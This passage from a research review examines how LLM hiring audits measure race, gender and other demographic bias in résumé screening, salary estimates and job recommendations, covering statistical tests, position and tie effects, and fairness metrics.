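McNemar's test shows whether chance could plausibly produce such a difference. If race has no systematic effect, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With *b* disagreements in one direction and *c* in the other, the difference *b* − *c* then has an expected value of zero and a variance of *b* + *c*. The test statistic is

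χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*),

where subtracting 1 is a small correction for the fact that *b* and *c* are whole numbers. Chance alone gives a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo the statistic is 509² / 1,396, or about 186. For GPT-5.4-mini it is 32² / 1,775, or about 0.6.

The test treats the pairs as independent, although each posting is used in four pairs. Gao and colleagues therefore also resampled whole postings 2,000 times, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points for GPT-3.5-turbo. Running 14 tests also makes a false positive more likely. Under a stricter threshold that corrects for this, the race gaps for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast are no longer significant, which leaves seven models that clearly favoured Black names.

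A model with a small average gap may still be sensitive to names. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers in 1,775 pairs, more than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but the differences nearly cancelled out. GPT-oss-120b accepted only 13% of profiles in the race test, and in almost half of those cases it rejected the same profile under the other name. Some of these disagreements may be random, since a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical outputs, as Keita and colleagues point out. Others may come from particular names rather than from race. (GPT-oss-120b accepted 45% of profiles in the gender test, so something besides the names probably differed between its two runs.)

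### What a gap of one or two points means for an applicant

An average gap of this size makes no difference to most applicants, but a few lose an interview because of it. GPT-3.5-turbo gave both profiles in a pair the same answer 94% of the time. In the remaining 6%, the applicant with the Black name got the less favorable answer about twice as often as the one with the white name.

How much a gap matters also depends on how many applicants the model accepts. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of profiles, so its impact ratio by race is about 0.98, well above the four-fifths threshold. But it rejected about 10% of Black-named profiles and 8% of white-named ones, so a Black name raised the risk of rejection by about a quarter. Claude 3 Haiku accepted only 25% of profiles. Its gender gap was 5.8 points, so it accepted about 22% of men and 28% of women, an impact ratio of 0.79. This is the only result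 in the table that falls below four-fifths, and it disadvantages men.

Small gaps in interview rates add up for people who apply often. Someone with a 10% chance of an interview per application has about a 12% chance of getting no interviews from 20 applications. At 8% per application, that rises to about 19%. This calculation assumes employers decide independently, which they would not do if they all used the same model.

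### Race and gender together

Averages by race or by gender can hide opposite effects within a group. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They randomly drew each résumé's work history, education and skills from real-world distributions and then randomly assigned a name, rather than using identical pairs, so the groups were equally qualified on average.

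Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.379 points higher, white women 0.223 points higher and Black men 0.303 points lower. The average difference was +0.038 for the two Black groups and +0.112 for the two white groups, so an audit by race alone would show a gap of only 0.07 points. It would miss that Black men scored lower by about four times that amount and that Black women scored higher.

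GPT-3.5 usually gave scores in multiples of five, so these averages reflect larger changes for some applicants rather than a slight shift for everyone. For example, Black men would lose 0.3 points on average if six in 100 lost five points and the other 94 lost nothing. With a cut-off of 80, which about 35% of résumés reached, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than similar white men. Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than similar white men, and white women were 1.4 percentage points more likely. The pattern held when the researchers gave the model a full job advertisement, with or without an equal-opportunity statement.

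In 2025, An and colleagues published an extended version of the study that covers more models. Their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five models tested scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than white men. Gao and colleagues report race gaps only for men and women combined, so a model in their panel that favours Black names overall could still disadvantage Black men.

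In an older, widely cited paper, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which compare texts instead of answering requests. They added names to 554 public résumés and selected the 10% most similar to each job description. For each model and each of nine occupations, they checked whether the selection contained equal numbers from each group, giving 27 tests each for race and gender. White names did significantly better in 85% of the race tests, and male names in 52% of the gender tests. White men's names did better than Black men's in all 27 tests comparing the two. These percentages are shares of tests, so they do not show how large the differences were.

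The racial result also depended on how common the names were. To mirror the US population, Wilson and Caliskan had chosen white names that appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large collection of text as the Black names. When they switched to equally common names, Black names did better in 52% of the tests and white names in 22%. The embedding models may therefore have been responding to how common a name was. Name frequency cannot explain the difference between Black women and Black men, whose names were already about equally common. Black women did better in 67% of those tests and Black men in 15%, the same order that An and colleagues found.

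### One model, five results

Gao and colleagues describe their main finding as a reversal between model generations, but only one of their models is from 2023. Other researchers have also tested GPT-3.5, and not all of them found that it favours white men.

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues started with 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They changed the names, pronouns and titles to signal four racial groups and two genders, and replaced each applicant's college with a similar one chosen at random. Eight models, including GPT-3.5, then read the résumé and interview transcript, wrote a summary and rated the candidate from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones. Because the district's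 racial diversity might have influenced the models, the researchers repeated the test on GPT-3.5 with a mostly white district in West Virginia and found similar results.

*Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2025) found no clear gender or racial bias in GPT-3.5-turbo when it rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. However, the study's statistical method sets weak effects to zero, so it could miss gaps as small as those in Gao and colleagues' audit.

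| Study of GPT-3.5 | What the model produced | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | yes or no to an interview | men favoured | white names favoured |
| An and colleagues | score from 0 to 100 | women favoured | Black men scored lowest, Black women highest |
| Gaebler and colleagues | rating from 1 to 5 for teaching jobs | women favoured | Black, Hispanic and Asian names favoured |
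| Iso and colleagues | match score from 1 to 10 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Keita and colleagues | salary estimate | men favoured | many differences among six groups |

The studies differ in jobs, names and prompts, and some used different versions of GPT-3.5. Gaebler and colleagues used one from January 2024, while Gao and colleagues date theirs to May 2023. The contrast between GPT-3.5-turbo and the newer models is well supported in Gao and colleagues' test, but a model's release date alone does not predict whom it will favour in a different test. Models from before the newest generation also favoured women. Wang and Wu (2024), in *JobFair*, found that seven of ten models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry, most strongly in healthcare.

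Gao and colleagues suspect that post-training causes the preference for women and minorities, as do Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*. Gao and colleagues find that models which favour white names also tend to favour men, which they see as support for a common cause. But in their results, the correlation between the race and gender gaps depends on GPT-3.5-turbo. It is about 0.3 across the 13 models that have both gaps, and about zero without that model.

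### Salary estimates and the wording of a résumé

A model that favours women for interviews may still suggest lower pay for them. In a November 2026 study, Keita and colleagues had five models estimate salaries from 2,484 public résumés, each in 12 versions covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Each model read every version once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert with fairness training. The average estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year.

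The male and female versions had the same work history, education and skills, but different names, honorifics, pronouns and stereotypical descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. To separate the effect of the descriptions from that of the identity header (the name, honorific and pronouns), Keita and colleagues combined each header with both sets of descriptions for 300 résumés. They ran this test on four of the models, since GPT-3.5 was no longer available.

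In the recruiter role, the male header alone raised the estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% in three models and had no significant effect in GPT-4o-mini. In the senior role, its only significant effect was a 2.0% increase in Llama. The male descriptions raised the estimate in every model and both roles, by 1.0% to 2.9%. Where the header had a significant effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the total gap.

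An audit that swaps only names would miss the effect of the descriptions, which probably matters for real applicants. Wilson and Caliskan cite research showing that women's résumés more often contain words such as "cared" and "volunteered", while men's more often contain "repaired" and "competed". But some differences in wording are relevant to a job, so some of the description effect may be fair. For example, a recruiter could reasonably read "technical lead" and "people manager", two phrases from the experiment, as different kinds of experience.

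### Choosing between a man and a woman without a résumé

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, left out the résumé. They took 332,044 advertisements from an Indian government job portal and asked six small open models whether "Mr. X" or "Ms. X" should get an interview, stating that the two were equally qualified. The models chose the woman in anywhere from 1.4% of cases (Ministral) to 87.3% (Gemma), with Llama-3.1 at 41.0%. Llama-3.1 declined to choose in 6% of cases, and the others in no more than 1.5%.

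These numbers are far larger than the gaps in the other audits because the prompt gave the model only the job and the candidate's gender, and asked for one name. They show which gender a model associates with a job but are a poor guide to how often it would reject a qualified woman. A model may rely less on stereotypes when it has real qualifications to assess. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored women higher both in jobs with many female workers and in jobs with few.

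The Indian study is more informative about *which* jobs the models chose women for. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted each model's cut-off so that the model chose women for exactly half of the advertisements, then measured how differently men and women were spread across occupations. The dissimilarity index, which is the share of either group that would have to change occupation for the two distributions to match, ranged from 21% to 38%. The models tended to choose men for construction work and women for personal care. Llama-3.1, which they examined most closely, was more likely to choose women when an advertisement offered flexible hours and men when it mentioned night shifts or frequent travel.

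For most models, the jobs that went to women also paid less. The pay gap was about 9% for Llama-3.1 and 57% for Ministral, although Llama-3 chose women for jobs that paid about 16% more. A model can therefore choose equal numbers of men and women overall and still steer women towards lower-paid work. About 2% of the advertisements stated a preference for one gender, and the models largely followed it, although employers in many countries could not lawfully do so.

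### Caste, national origin, education and age

There is less evidence for characteristics other than race and gender. To test for caste bias, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, added Indian names to identical résumés, some with surnames from legally protected castes and tribes and others with surnames from outside those groups. Four recent open models showed no significant average difference between the two sets of names, but individual scores sometimes differed sharply. GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar", whose surname is from the protected group, and "Pooja Duraisamy" the same score of 85 for an IT job. When the researchers removed two required qualifications from both résumés, Nadar's score fell to 55 and Duraisamy's only to 78. In another example, with a different model, the applicant from the protected group scored 23 points higher. The researchers chose these cases after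 seeing the results, so they are better evidence of unstable scoring than of caste bias.

*Invisible Filters* (2025), a smaller experiment on Indian interview transcripts, also found no significant effect from names that signalled caste or region. It had only 400 data points, so it could easily have missed a gap of one or two points. Roy and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zaveri and Shah in which models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, so the question is still open.

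Evidence on national origin comes mainly from names associated with other countries. Iso and colleagues used names from eight places, including Mexico, Ghana, Japan and China, but grouped the results by race. Early Mistral models gave Asian names lower scores than white ones, while the newer GPT and Llama models showed no such difference. Keita and colleagues included Arab applicants, whom most audits leave out, and signalled their background with a name, a language and memberships. Differences between the six groups varied a lot by model. In the recruiter role, 19 of 30 comparisons were significant for GPT-3.5 and none for Llama. The results for white applicants are also hard to interpret, because models asked to identify the applicant's group identified white applicants correctly only 8% of the time. Neither study stated an applicant's nationality or right to work, which a real employer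 might consider.

Iso and colleagues tested the effect of education by swapping college names on real résumés, comparing Ivy League universities with historically Black colleges, women's colleges and lesser-known colleges. Across their 12 models, the college affected scores in more occupations than gender or race did. In Llama-3.1, it affected scores in 40% of occupations, up from 20% in the previous version. But the effects in Llama-3.1 were tiny where the college could reveal race or sex. On a ten-point scale, the model scored graduates of historically Black or women's colleges within 0.04 points of Ivy League graduates on average. In the oldest Llama model, these differences reached 0.46 points.

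Age is the most obvious omission. Gao and colleagues kept it constant within each comparison, as did Keita and colleagues, and none of the other audits described here varied it. Yet the review of field experiments that Keita and colleagues cite on disability also found that older applicants faced at least as much discrimination as ethnic minorities. Age is harder to test than race because older applicants usually have more experience. Changing only the graduation year leaves a gap in the work history, and filling that gap changes the applicant's qualifications.

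### What paired audits miss about real applicants

A paired audit leaves out any differences between groups in experience, education and the way applicants describe themselves. Gaebler and colleagues had real applications, so they could compare results with and without those differences. With the original names in place, GPT-3.5 gave the top rating of 5 to a larger share of Black and Hispanic applicants than of white ones. A larger share of white applicants received at least a 4, and the shares receiving at least a 3 were nearly equal. The sample was too small to estimate these differences precisely, but their direction depended on the cut-off. The paired test on the same applications showed only that a minority name tended to raise the rating.

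The result of an audit also depends on its mix of strong and weak candidates. In Roy and colleagues' examples, scores were equal on complete résumés and diverged only when applicants lacked required qualifications. If this pattern is common, the average gap will depend on how many applicants are near the cut-off, and an audit with mostly strong or mostly weak profiles will understate the gap.

Deleting names and pronouns before scoring guarantees that a model passes a name-swap audit. But when Gaebler and colleagues removed these details and college names from real applications, a simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and gender quite accurately from the remaining text, and the differences in GPT-3.5's selection rates hardly changed.

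## How the design of an audit changes its result

The audits of GPT-3.5 have produced conflicting results about whom it favours, but they differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference caused the conflict. A better approach is to give the same models the same applications and change only the test's design.

### Rating applicants alone or ranking them together

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) compared three audit designs using requests for charitable aid. Fourteen models rated appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked small groups of appeals, or divided $10,000 among the claimants in a group. Names in the appeals signalled each claimant's race and gender. In the ratings, Asian claimants scored 0.05 points higher than white claimants, and Black claimants 0.09 points higher. In the rankings, Asian claimants came 0.067 places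 lower than white claimants, the equivalent of dropping one place in every 15 rankings, while Black claimants did about as well as white ones. These effects are tiny, but the direction of the bias an auditor found between Asian and white claimants would depend on whether the audit used ratings or rankings.

The models also behaved differently when the comparison was obvious. When the appeals in a group were identical except for the names, most models split the money equally almost every time. When the appeals also described different circumstances, the average gap between white and other claimants rose from $36 to $121. Some of that rise may be noise, because Lukk measured the size of each model's gap regardless of which group received more, and payments vary more when the appeals themselves differ.

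Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tried to reproduce Lukk's finding that models favour minorities in ratings but penalise some of them in rankings, this time in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In each field they put 40 names on each of 12 profiles, and the models rated one applicant, accepted or rejected one, or ranked four with ties allowed. They compared three racial groups with white applicants, and women with men, in each field and format. None of these 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

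The null result is strongest for Black applicants in hiring, where Vohra and Ravikiran collected extra rankings and could rule out a gap of 0.067 places between Black and white applicants. However, Lukk had found the ranking penalty for Asian claimants, and the new estimates for Asian applicants are too imprecise to rule out a penalty of that size. The rankings in lending and triage do not rule it out either. In the hiring ratings, Black applicants still scored 0.047 points higher than white applicants, about half of Lukk's figure, so they may have a slight advantage.

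Vohra and Ravikiran also tested whether their method could detect bias by planting disparities of known size in the triage rankings. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not distinguish gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. When they reran Lukk's appeals on their five models, both effects were in the original direction, but neither was statistically significant.

### Allowing or forbidding ties

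Lukk's task required the models to rank without ties, while Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, which may explain part of the difference between their results. When four applications differed only in names that signalled race, the models Vohra and Ravikiran tested tied them every time. The models also always tied applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties do not show special caution about race.

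A model might also tie applicants because it recognises a fairness test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models what a request was for, the models described 89% of the obvious racial comparisons and 89% of the hobby and neighbourhood comparisons as tests of fairness or bias, but only 2% of the racial comparisons hidden among applications of varying quality. Identical content and a recognisable test therefore occurred together, so the experiment cannot show which one led to the ties.

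In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) directly varied whether the prompt forbade, allowed or encouraged ties. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made versions of each by adding a section on activities and interests that suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, or no particular background. Nine open-weight models compared each version with the original résumé, in both orders. The experiment included 41,717 comparisons in total, some of them directly against the Anglo versions.

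Seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time when ties were allowed. When the models had to choose, they mostly picked whichever résumé came first. They also picked résumés with the added section more often, whatever it contained. The neutral version won 65% of its comparisons, and the five ethnic versions won 59% to 63%. In forced choices against Anglo résumés, the selection-rate ratio was 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination under the four-fifths rule, but the disparity disappeared when ties were allowed.

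When an audit forces a choice between two applicants, the ratio of the two groups' selection rates falls quickly because every win for one is a loss for the other. If minority résumés win 45 of 100 comparisons, the ratio is 45/55, or 0.82. If they win 28, it is 28/72, or 0.39. An employer screening applicants could advance both, so a ratio from forced pairs is not comparable to an impact ratio calculated from real selection rates.

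Chen and Xiao attribute the 0.39 to position and content effects rather than ethnic bias. If these pairs also ran in both orders, position alone cannot explain it, because a model that always chose the first résumé would give each side half the wins. Something in the text probably affected the choice. The applicant's apparent background could have done so, but the groups' sections also differed in wording and content, and the models may have favored some of the activities. When the models scored résumés individually, any common difference between minority and Anglo versions was below 0.13 points out of 100.

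### The order in which candidates appear

The usual test for position bias is to swap the order of two candidates and ask the model again. A model that chooses the first candidate both times is responding to position rather than content. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reports this test for models that compared text summaries. The smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 chose the same position after the swap in 56% of pairs, and the largest did so in 18%. In hiring, *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found that the choices of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed markedly when the same candidates appeared in a different order.

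Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, measured gender and position effects together. He had 22 models choose between two CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, for jobs in 70 professions. He then swapped the names and asked again. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time and the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time. All 22 favoured women, and 21 favoured the candidate listed first.

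These two averages show why the order matters. Suppose being listed first adds *p* percentage points to a candidate's chance, being listed second subtracts *p*, and a woman's name adds *g*. The woman's chance is then

- 50 + *p* + *g* when she is listed first
- 50 − *p* + *g* when she is listed second.

The average is 50 + *g* because *p* cancels. Rozado's results give *p* = 13.5 and *g* = 6.9, which would produce the following choices if the two effects add.

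| | Woman chosen | Man chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Woman listed first | 70.4% | 29.6% |
| Man listed first | 43.4% | 56.6% |
| Average of both orders | 56.9% | 43.1% |

Rozado swapped the names, so each gender appeared once in each position and once on each CV. Neither position nor the quality of the CVs can therefore explain the models' preference for women. An auditor who always listed the man first would have concluded that the models preferred men.

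The size of that preference depends on the format. When the same models scored CVs individually from 1 to 10, women's average advantage was only 0.09 standard deviations, and it was not significant in any single model. Very small cues also affected the forced choices. Candidates with pronouns after their names won 53.0% of the time against candidates without them. With the names removed, "Candidate A" beat "Candidate B" 52.3% of the time. Rozado's results are therefore consistent with a slight preference for women that matters mostly when the model detects little other difference between two candidates. The models could not choose a tie, so the study cannot show how often they would have rated the candidates equal.

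Averaging results over both candidate orders has limits too, because position bias can hide a gender preference. A model that always picks the first candidate chooses women 100% of the time when they are listed first and 0% when they are listed second. The average is 50%, which doesn't show whether the model would favor one gender without the position bias. Averaging in an audit also doesn't help an applicant whose résumé the employer's system reads in only one order.

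Position bias can also favour later candidates. Roy and colleagues tested four recent open models on résumés whose relative strength they controlled by removing required qualifications or adding preferred ones. All four models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. When it came first, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half the time. In groups of four, the strongest résumé did best when it was listed last. An employer therefore cannot correct for position with a fixed adjustment taken from another study.

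Vohra and Ravikiran found a smaller position effect in the usual direction. Being listed first improved a candidate's ranking by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect in the same rankings was 0.049. The estimates are too imprecise to show that position mattered more, but its effect was at least about as large as any demographic effect they measured.

Longer lists need to be tested in more than two orders. Roy and colleagues could run all 24 orders of four candidates, but ten candidates have over 3.6 million. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (Du and Liu, 2026) describes a method from earlier research on recommendation that takes fewer queries. It queries the model several times, with the candidates in a new random order each time.

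### Yes/no answers, scores and rankings

To compare forms of answer, Roy and colleagues asked each model for a yes/no decision, a rating from 1 to 5 and a score from 0 to 100 on the same résumés. They repeated every request 20 times. The table shows the share of 14 jobs in which the model's average answer became less favourable after the researchers removed required qualifications. The first figure in each cell is for one missing qualification and the second is for three.

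| Model | Yes or no | Rating from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 7%, 36% | 64%, 71% | 86%, 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50%, 86% | 93%, 100% | 79%, 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0%, 14% | 43%, 71% | 79%, 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71%, 79% | 79%, 93% | 100%, 100% |

The comparison slightly favors scores, because a score that varied at random would fall about half the time, while a yes/no answer can easily stay the same. But with three qualifications missing, the scores fell in nearly every job, so they clearly carried information that the yes/no answers lost. For a software job, MiniMax-M3's average score dropped from 72.0 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were missing, yet the model still recommended the applicant every time.

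Yes/no answers can hide bias, just as they can hide missing qualifications. If a name lowers an applicant's score from 80 to 75 and the model outputs yes for anyone above 60, a yes/no audit will show no effect. That result is correct for an employer who uses the model this way, but it is of little use to one who ranks applicants by score. A yes/no audit therefore needs either many pairs or applicants close to the cut-off.

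The same score means different things in different models. Roy and colleagues found that the cut-off that best matched each model's own yes/no decisions ranged from 53 to 73. They also had the models check for each qualification separately. A recruiter can verify these checks, but the share of missing required qualifications that the models detected ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

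### Reactions to irrelevant edits

A changed decision after a name swap may look like evidence of racial or gender bias, but the model might have reacted to any change of name. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, tested this with four embedding models that ranked résumés by their similarity to a job posting. They measured exclusion, the share of résumés in the top *n* that drop out after an edit:

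exclusion = (top-*n* résumés that fall below rank *n* after the edit) / *n*.

Changing the race or gender signalled by the name pushed an average of 46% of résumés out of the top five. Replacing a name with another from the same racial and gender group had a similar effect. Formatting also affected the rankings, and for one model, mistral-embed, replacing line breaks with spaces pushed 73% of résumés out of the top five. These résumés were synthetic and often resembled one another, so small changes in similarity could reorder them. Résumés from a public collection were more stable but showed the same pattern.

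Exclusion counts alone therefore cannot distinguish demographic bias from general instability. Comparing name changes in both directions gives better evidence. With mistral-embed, 63% of top-five résumés dropped out when a man's name became a woman's, but only 28% did when a woman's became a man's. Instability alone would probably have produced similar rates in both directions. With the other three models, more résumés dropped out when a woman's name became a man's.

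Same-group swaps would also help interpret audits of instruction-following models. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, for example, GPT-5.4-mini often changed its answer when the name changed, although its average racial gap was close to zero. Swapping one white name for another would show how often the answer changes when the name is different but the implied race is the same.

### Whether the model picks the better candidate

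A screener that chose applicants at random would show no demographic gap on average, but it would be useless. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, therefore tested whether models respond to relevant differences as well as whether they ignore irrelevant ones. If *R*(*c*) is the set of job-relevant qualifications that candidate *c* has, their two axioms are:

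- Strict preference: if *R*(*c*) contains everything in *R*(*c*′) and something more, the screener should prefer *c*.
- Indifference: if *R*(*c*) = *R*(*c*′), the screener should treat the two as equal, whatever else differs.

Under the axioms, for example, an applicant with Python and SQL should rank above one with only Python if the job calls for both. The axioms do not determine how to rank an applicant with only Python against one with only SQL, although recruiters often face such choices.

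Each axiom has a measure. Criterion validity is the share of unequal pairs in which the model picks the better candidate. Discriminant validity is the share of equal pairs in which it abstains by declaring a tie. Castleman and colleagues used language models to write résumés that met every requirement in a job advertisement. To make unequal pairs, they removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones. For the equal pairs, they reworded a résumé and added names, awards or memberships that signalled race and gender.

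The results below are for software engineering jobs. Where the first two percentages in a row add up to less than 100%, the remainder is the share of pairs in which the model chose the weaker candidate, apart from rounding.

| Model | Chose the better candidate | Abstained although one was better | Abstained between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 3% | 95% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 4% | 37% |
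| GPT-5 | 94% | 4% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 6% | 99% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 90% | 9% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89% | 9% | 75% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 20% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 12% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 26% | 96% |

Either measure can mislead on its own. Llama 3.3 70B did well on equal pairs partly because it abstained so often, and a model that always abstained would score 100% on those pairs. Gemma 3 12B nearly always picked the better candidate when there was one, but it usually picked one even when the two were equal.

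The models were less accurate when candidates differed by only one qualification. Across all the main jobs, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in 87% or 93% of these pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés, while GPT-4o-mini did so in only 50% or 59%. Criterion validity also fell by an average of nine percentage points on résumés adapted from real ones posted on Reddit. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

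Letting models abstain did not always remove demographic differences. For nurse practitioner jobs, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the woman in 31% of equal pairs and the man in 17%, and abstained in the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained in 98% and chose each gender in 1%. Differences were also larger when awards and memberships stated race or gender than when names were the only cue. With names alone, the models chose white men over an equal rival in 10% of pairs and the other three groups in 11% or 12%. With awards and memberships, they chose white men in 14% and the other groups in 22% to 25%.

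### What an audit needs to report

An audit's result is hard to interpret without the exact prompt, the answers it allowed and the number of ties. If the model compared candidates, the auditor should also report results separately for each order in which the candidates were presented. Swapping names within the same demographic group shows how much change to expect without any demographic difference.

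A finding of no bias also needs evidence that the test could have found some. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of three models, checked this by confirming that the models responded to real differences in candidate quality. Race and gender effects were very small, even with weaker candidates and looser prompts. The auditor should also state the smallest gap the sample could reliably detect. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, for example, that was 0.074 places for Black applicants in hiring after the extra data, but 0.232 places in triage.

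Groups must also have equally strong applications in every part of the analysis. Vohra and Ravikiran tested different prompt wordings on a subset of their profiles that accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications. Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower under one wording, but the effect of the wording shrank to 0.01 points when the researchers compared scores on the same applications.

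Many real systems force a ranking, although critics of forced-choice audits recommend that audits allow ties. Castleman and colleagues note that employers often need a definite top *K*, and Du and Liu point out that a recruitment agency can send a client only a few candidates at a time. If two equally good applicants compete for one interview, a slight preference that doesn't appear in individual scores can decide who gets it. In such cases, a forced-choice audit is the relevant test if it uses the same number of candidates, ordering and cut-off as the real system.

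An employer with one interview left and three tied applicants can draw lots or ask a recruiter to compare them, rather than have the model break the tie. Drawing lots gives all three the same chance, whatever their names and wherever they appeared in the prompt.

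## Experiments on job recommendations and career advice

Someone who asks a language model for career advice sees only their own answer, so they cannot tell whether the model would have suggested better-paid work to a person of another sex or nationality. Researchers can test this by sending the same request many times and changing only what it reveals about the person. Their results for gender differ from those in screening, where many recent models slightly favour women.

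### Which jobs the models suggest

In an early experiment for *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models* (2023), Salinas, Shah and colleagues asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) and Meta's LLaMA for job ideas for a friend who had just lost a job in the United States and might have to return to another country. The researchers varied the friend's pronoun and the country, worded the request in three ways, and collected 50 answers for each combination. Each answer listed jobs with their average pay. They gave LLaMA, a base model, the start of a list to continue.

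Both models suggested assistant and administrative jobs more often for women, and trades such as plumbing and welding more often for men. In two of the three wordings, ChatGPT was over 20 percentage points more likely to suggest driving, warehouse or labouring work for men. LLaMA's largest gender difference for any type of job was under ten points, but its answers also varied more, with 6,106 different job titles, including "Arabian Princess", compared with ChatGPT's 614.

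Nationality made a larger difference, mainly for Mexicans. ChatGPT suggested software and engineering jobs to them in fewer than 15% of answers. For every other nationality, the figure was over 90% in two of the three wordings. The median pay of the jobs it suggested was about $30,000 for Mexicans and between $85,000 and $106,000 for the other 18 nationalities.

When the request mentioned no country, however, the median was $33,000 for men and $45,000 for women. Mexicans therefore got roughly the same advice as a friend of no stated nationality, while everyone else got advice for much better-paid work. Perhaps mentioning the risk of having to leave the country led ChatGPT to give advice suited to a skilled worker on an employment visa, except when the friend was Mexican. Salinas and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their request without a country also had other differences in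 wording.

ChatGPT's pay figures showed no consistent gap between men and women. Within nationalities, the median was higher for men in eight cases, higher for women in six and equal in five. ChatGPT often suggested jobs to men and women in proportions similar to those in US labour statistics, but its pay figures for the two were almost the same, so it understated the real pay gap.

Later work on newer models has found similar occupational stereotypes in other tasks. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) tested which occupations Llama-3.1-70B linked with different groups, without asking it for advice. The model linked 44% of men but 10% of women with software engineering, and every Hispanic person with teaching or nursing. In *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026), GPT-4o judged ten times whether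 an engineering job advertisement suited a search query. It called the advertisement a bad match seven times when the query mentioned females and never when the query mentioned males. For a nursing job, it called the advertisement a bad match all ten times for males and never for females. These are selected cases with large differences, so they do not show how often such judgements occur.

Gaps can be much smaller when people specify the work they want. *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, an audit of China's four largest job boards, used male and female profiles that differed only in gender and sought work in the same industry and occupation. Jobs recommended to women paid 0.2% less and required 0.9% less experience than those recommended to men. Their ads also used slightly more stereotypically female language, such as requests for patience or beauty. These boards are not chatbots,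 but the contrast suggests that some of the stereotyping in Salinas and colleagues' experiment arose because the prompts gave the models almost no other information about the friend.

### Measuring how much a list changes

Pay and job type are easy to interpret, but they cover only part of what a recommender returns. *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced FaiRLLM, a widely used test that measures how much the whole list changes when the request mentions the user's identity. The test first requests a list without mentioning identity, then adds one detail, such as the user's race, and compares the two lists.

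The simplest measure of similarity is the Jaccard index. If *R* is the neutral list and *R*_*a* is the list for group *a*, then

Jaccard = |*R* ∩ *R*_*a*| / |*R* ∪ *R*_*a*|,

the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items in both lists. Two lists of five jobs that share three contain seven distinct jobs, so their similarity is 3/7, or 0.43.

Jaccard ignores order, but a second measure, SERP\*, gives more weight to shared items near the top of the group's list. In a list of *K* items, a shared item at rank *r* contributes (*K* − *r* + 1) / [*K*(*K* + 1)/2]. With five jobs, three shared jobs score 12/15, or 0.8, if they are in the first three places and 6/15, or 0.4, if they are in the last three. A third measure, PRAG\*, also depends on whether the shared items keep their relative order.

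Zhang and colleagues average the similarity over many requests to get one number, Sim(*a*), for each group. They then calculate two unfairness scores:

- SNSR = the highest Sim(*a*) − the lowest Sim(*a*)
- SNSV = the standard deviation of Sim(*a*) across groups.

If one group's lists have an average similarity of 0.67 to the neutral lists and another group's lists average 0.43, SNSR is 0.24 and SNSV is 0.12. Higher scores mean that similarity to the neutral lists differs more between groups.

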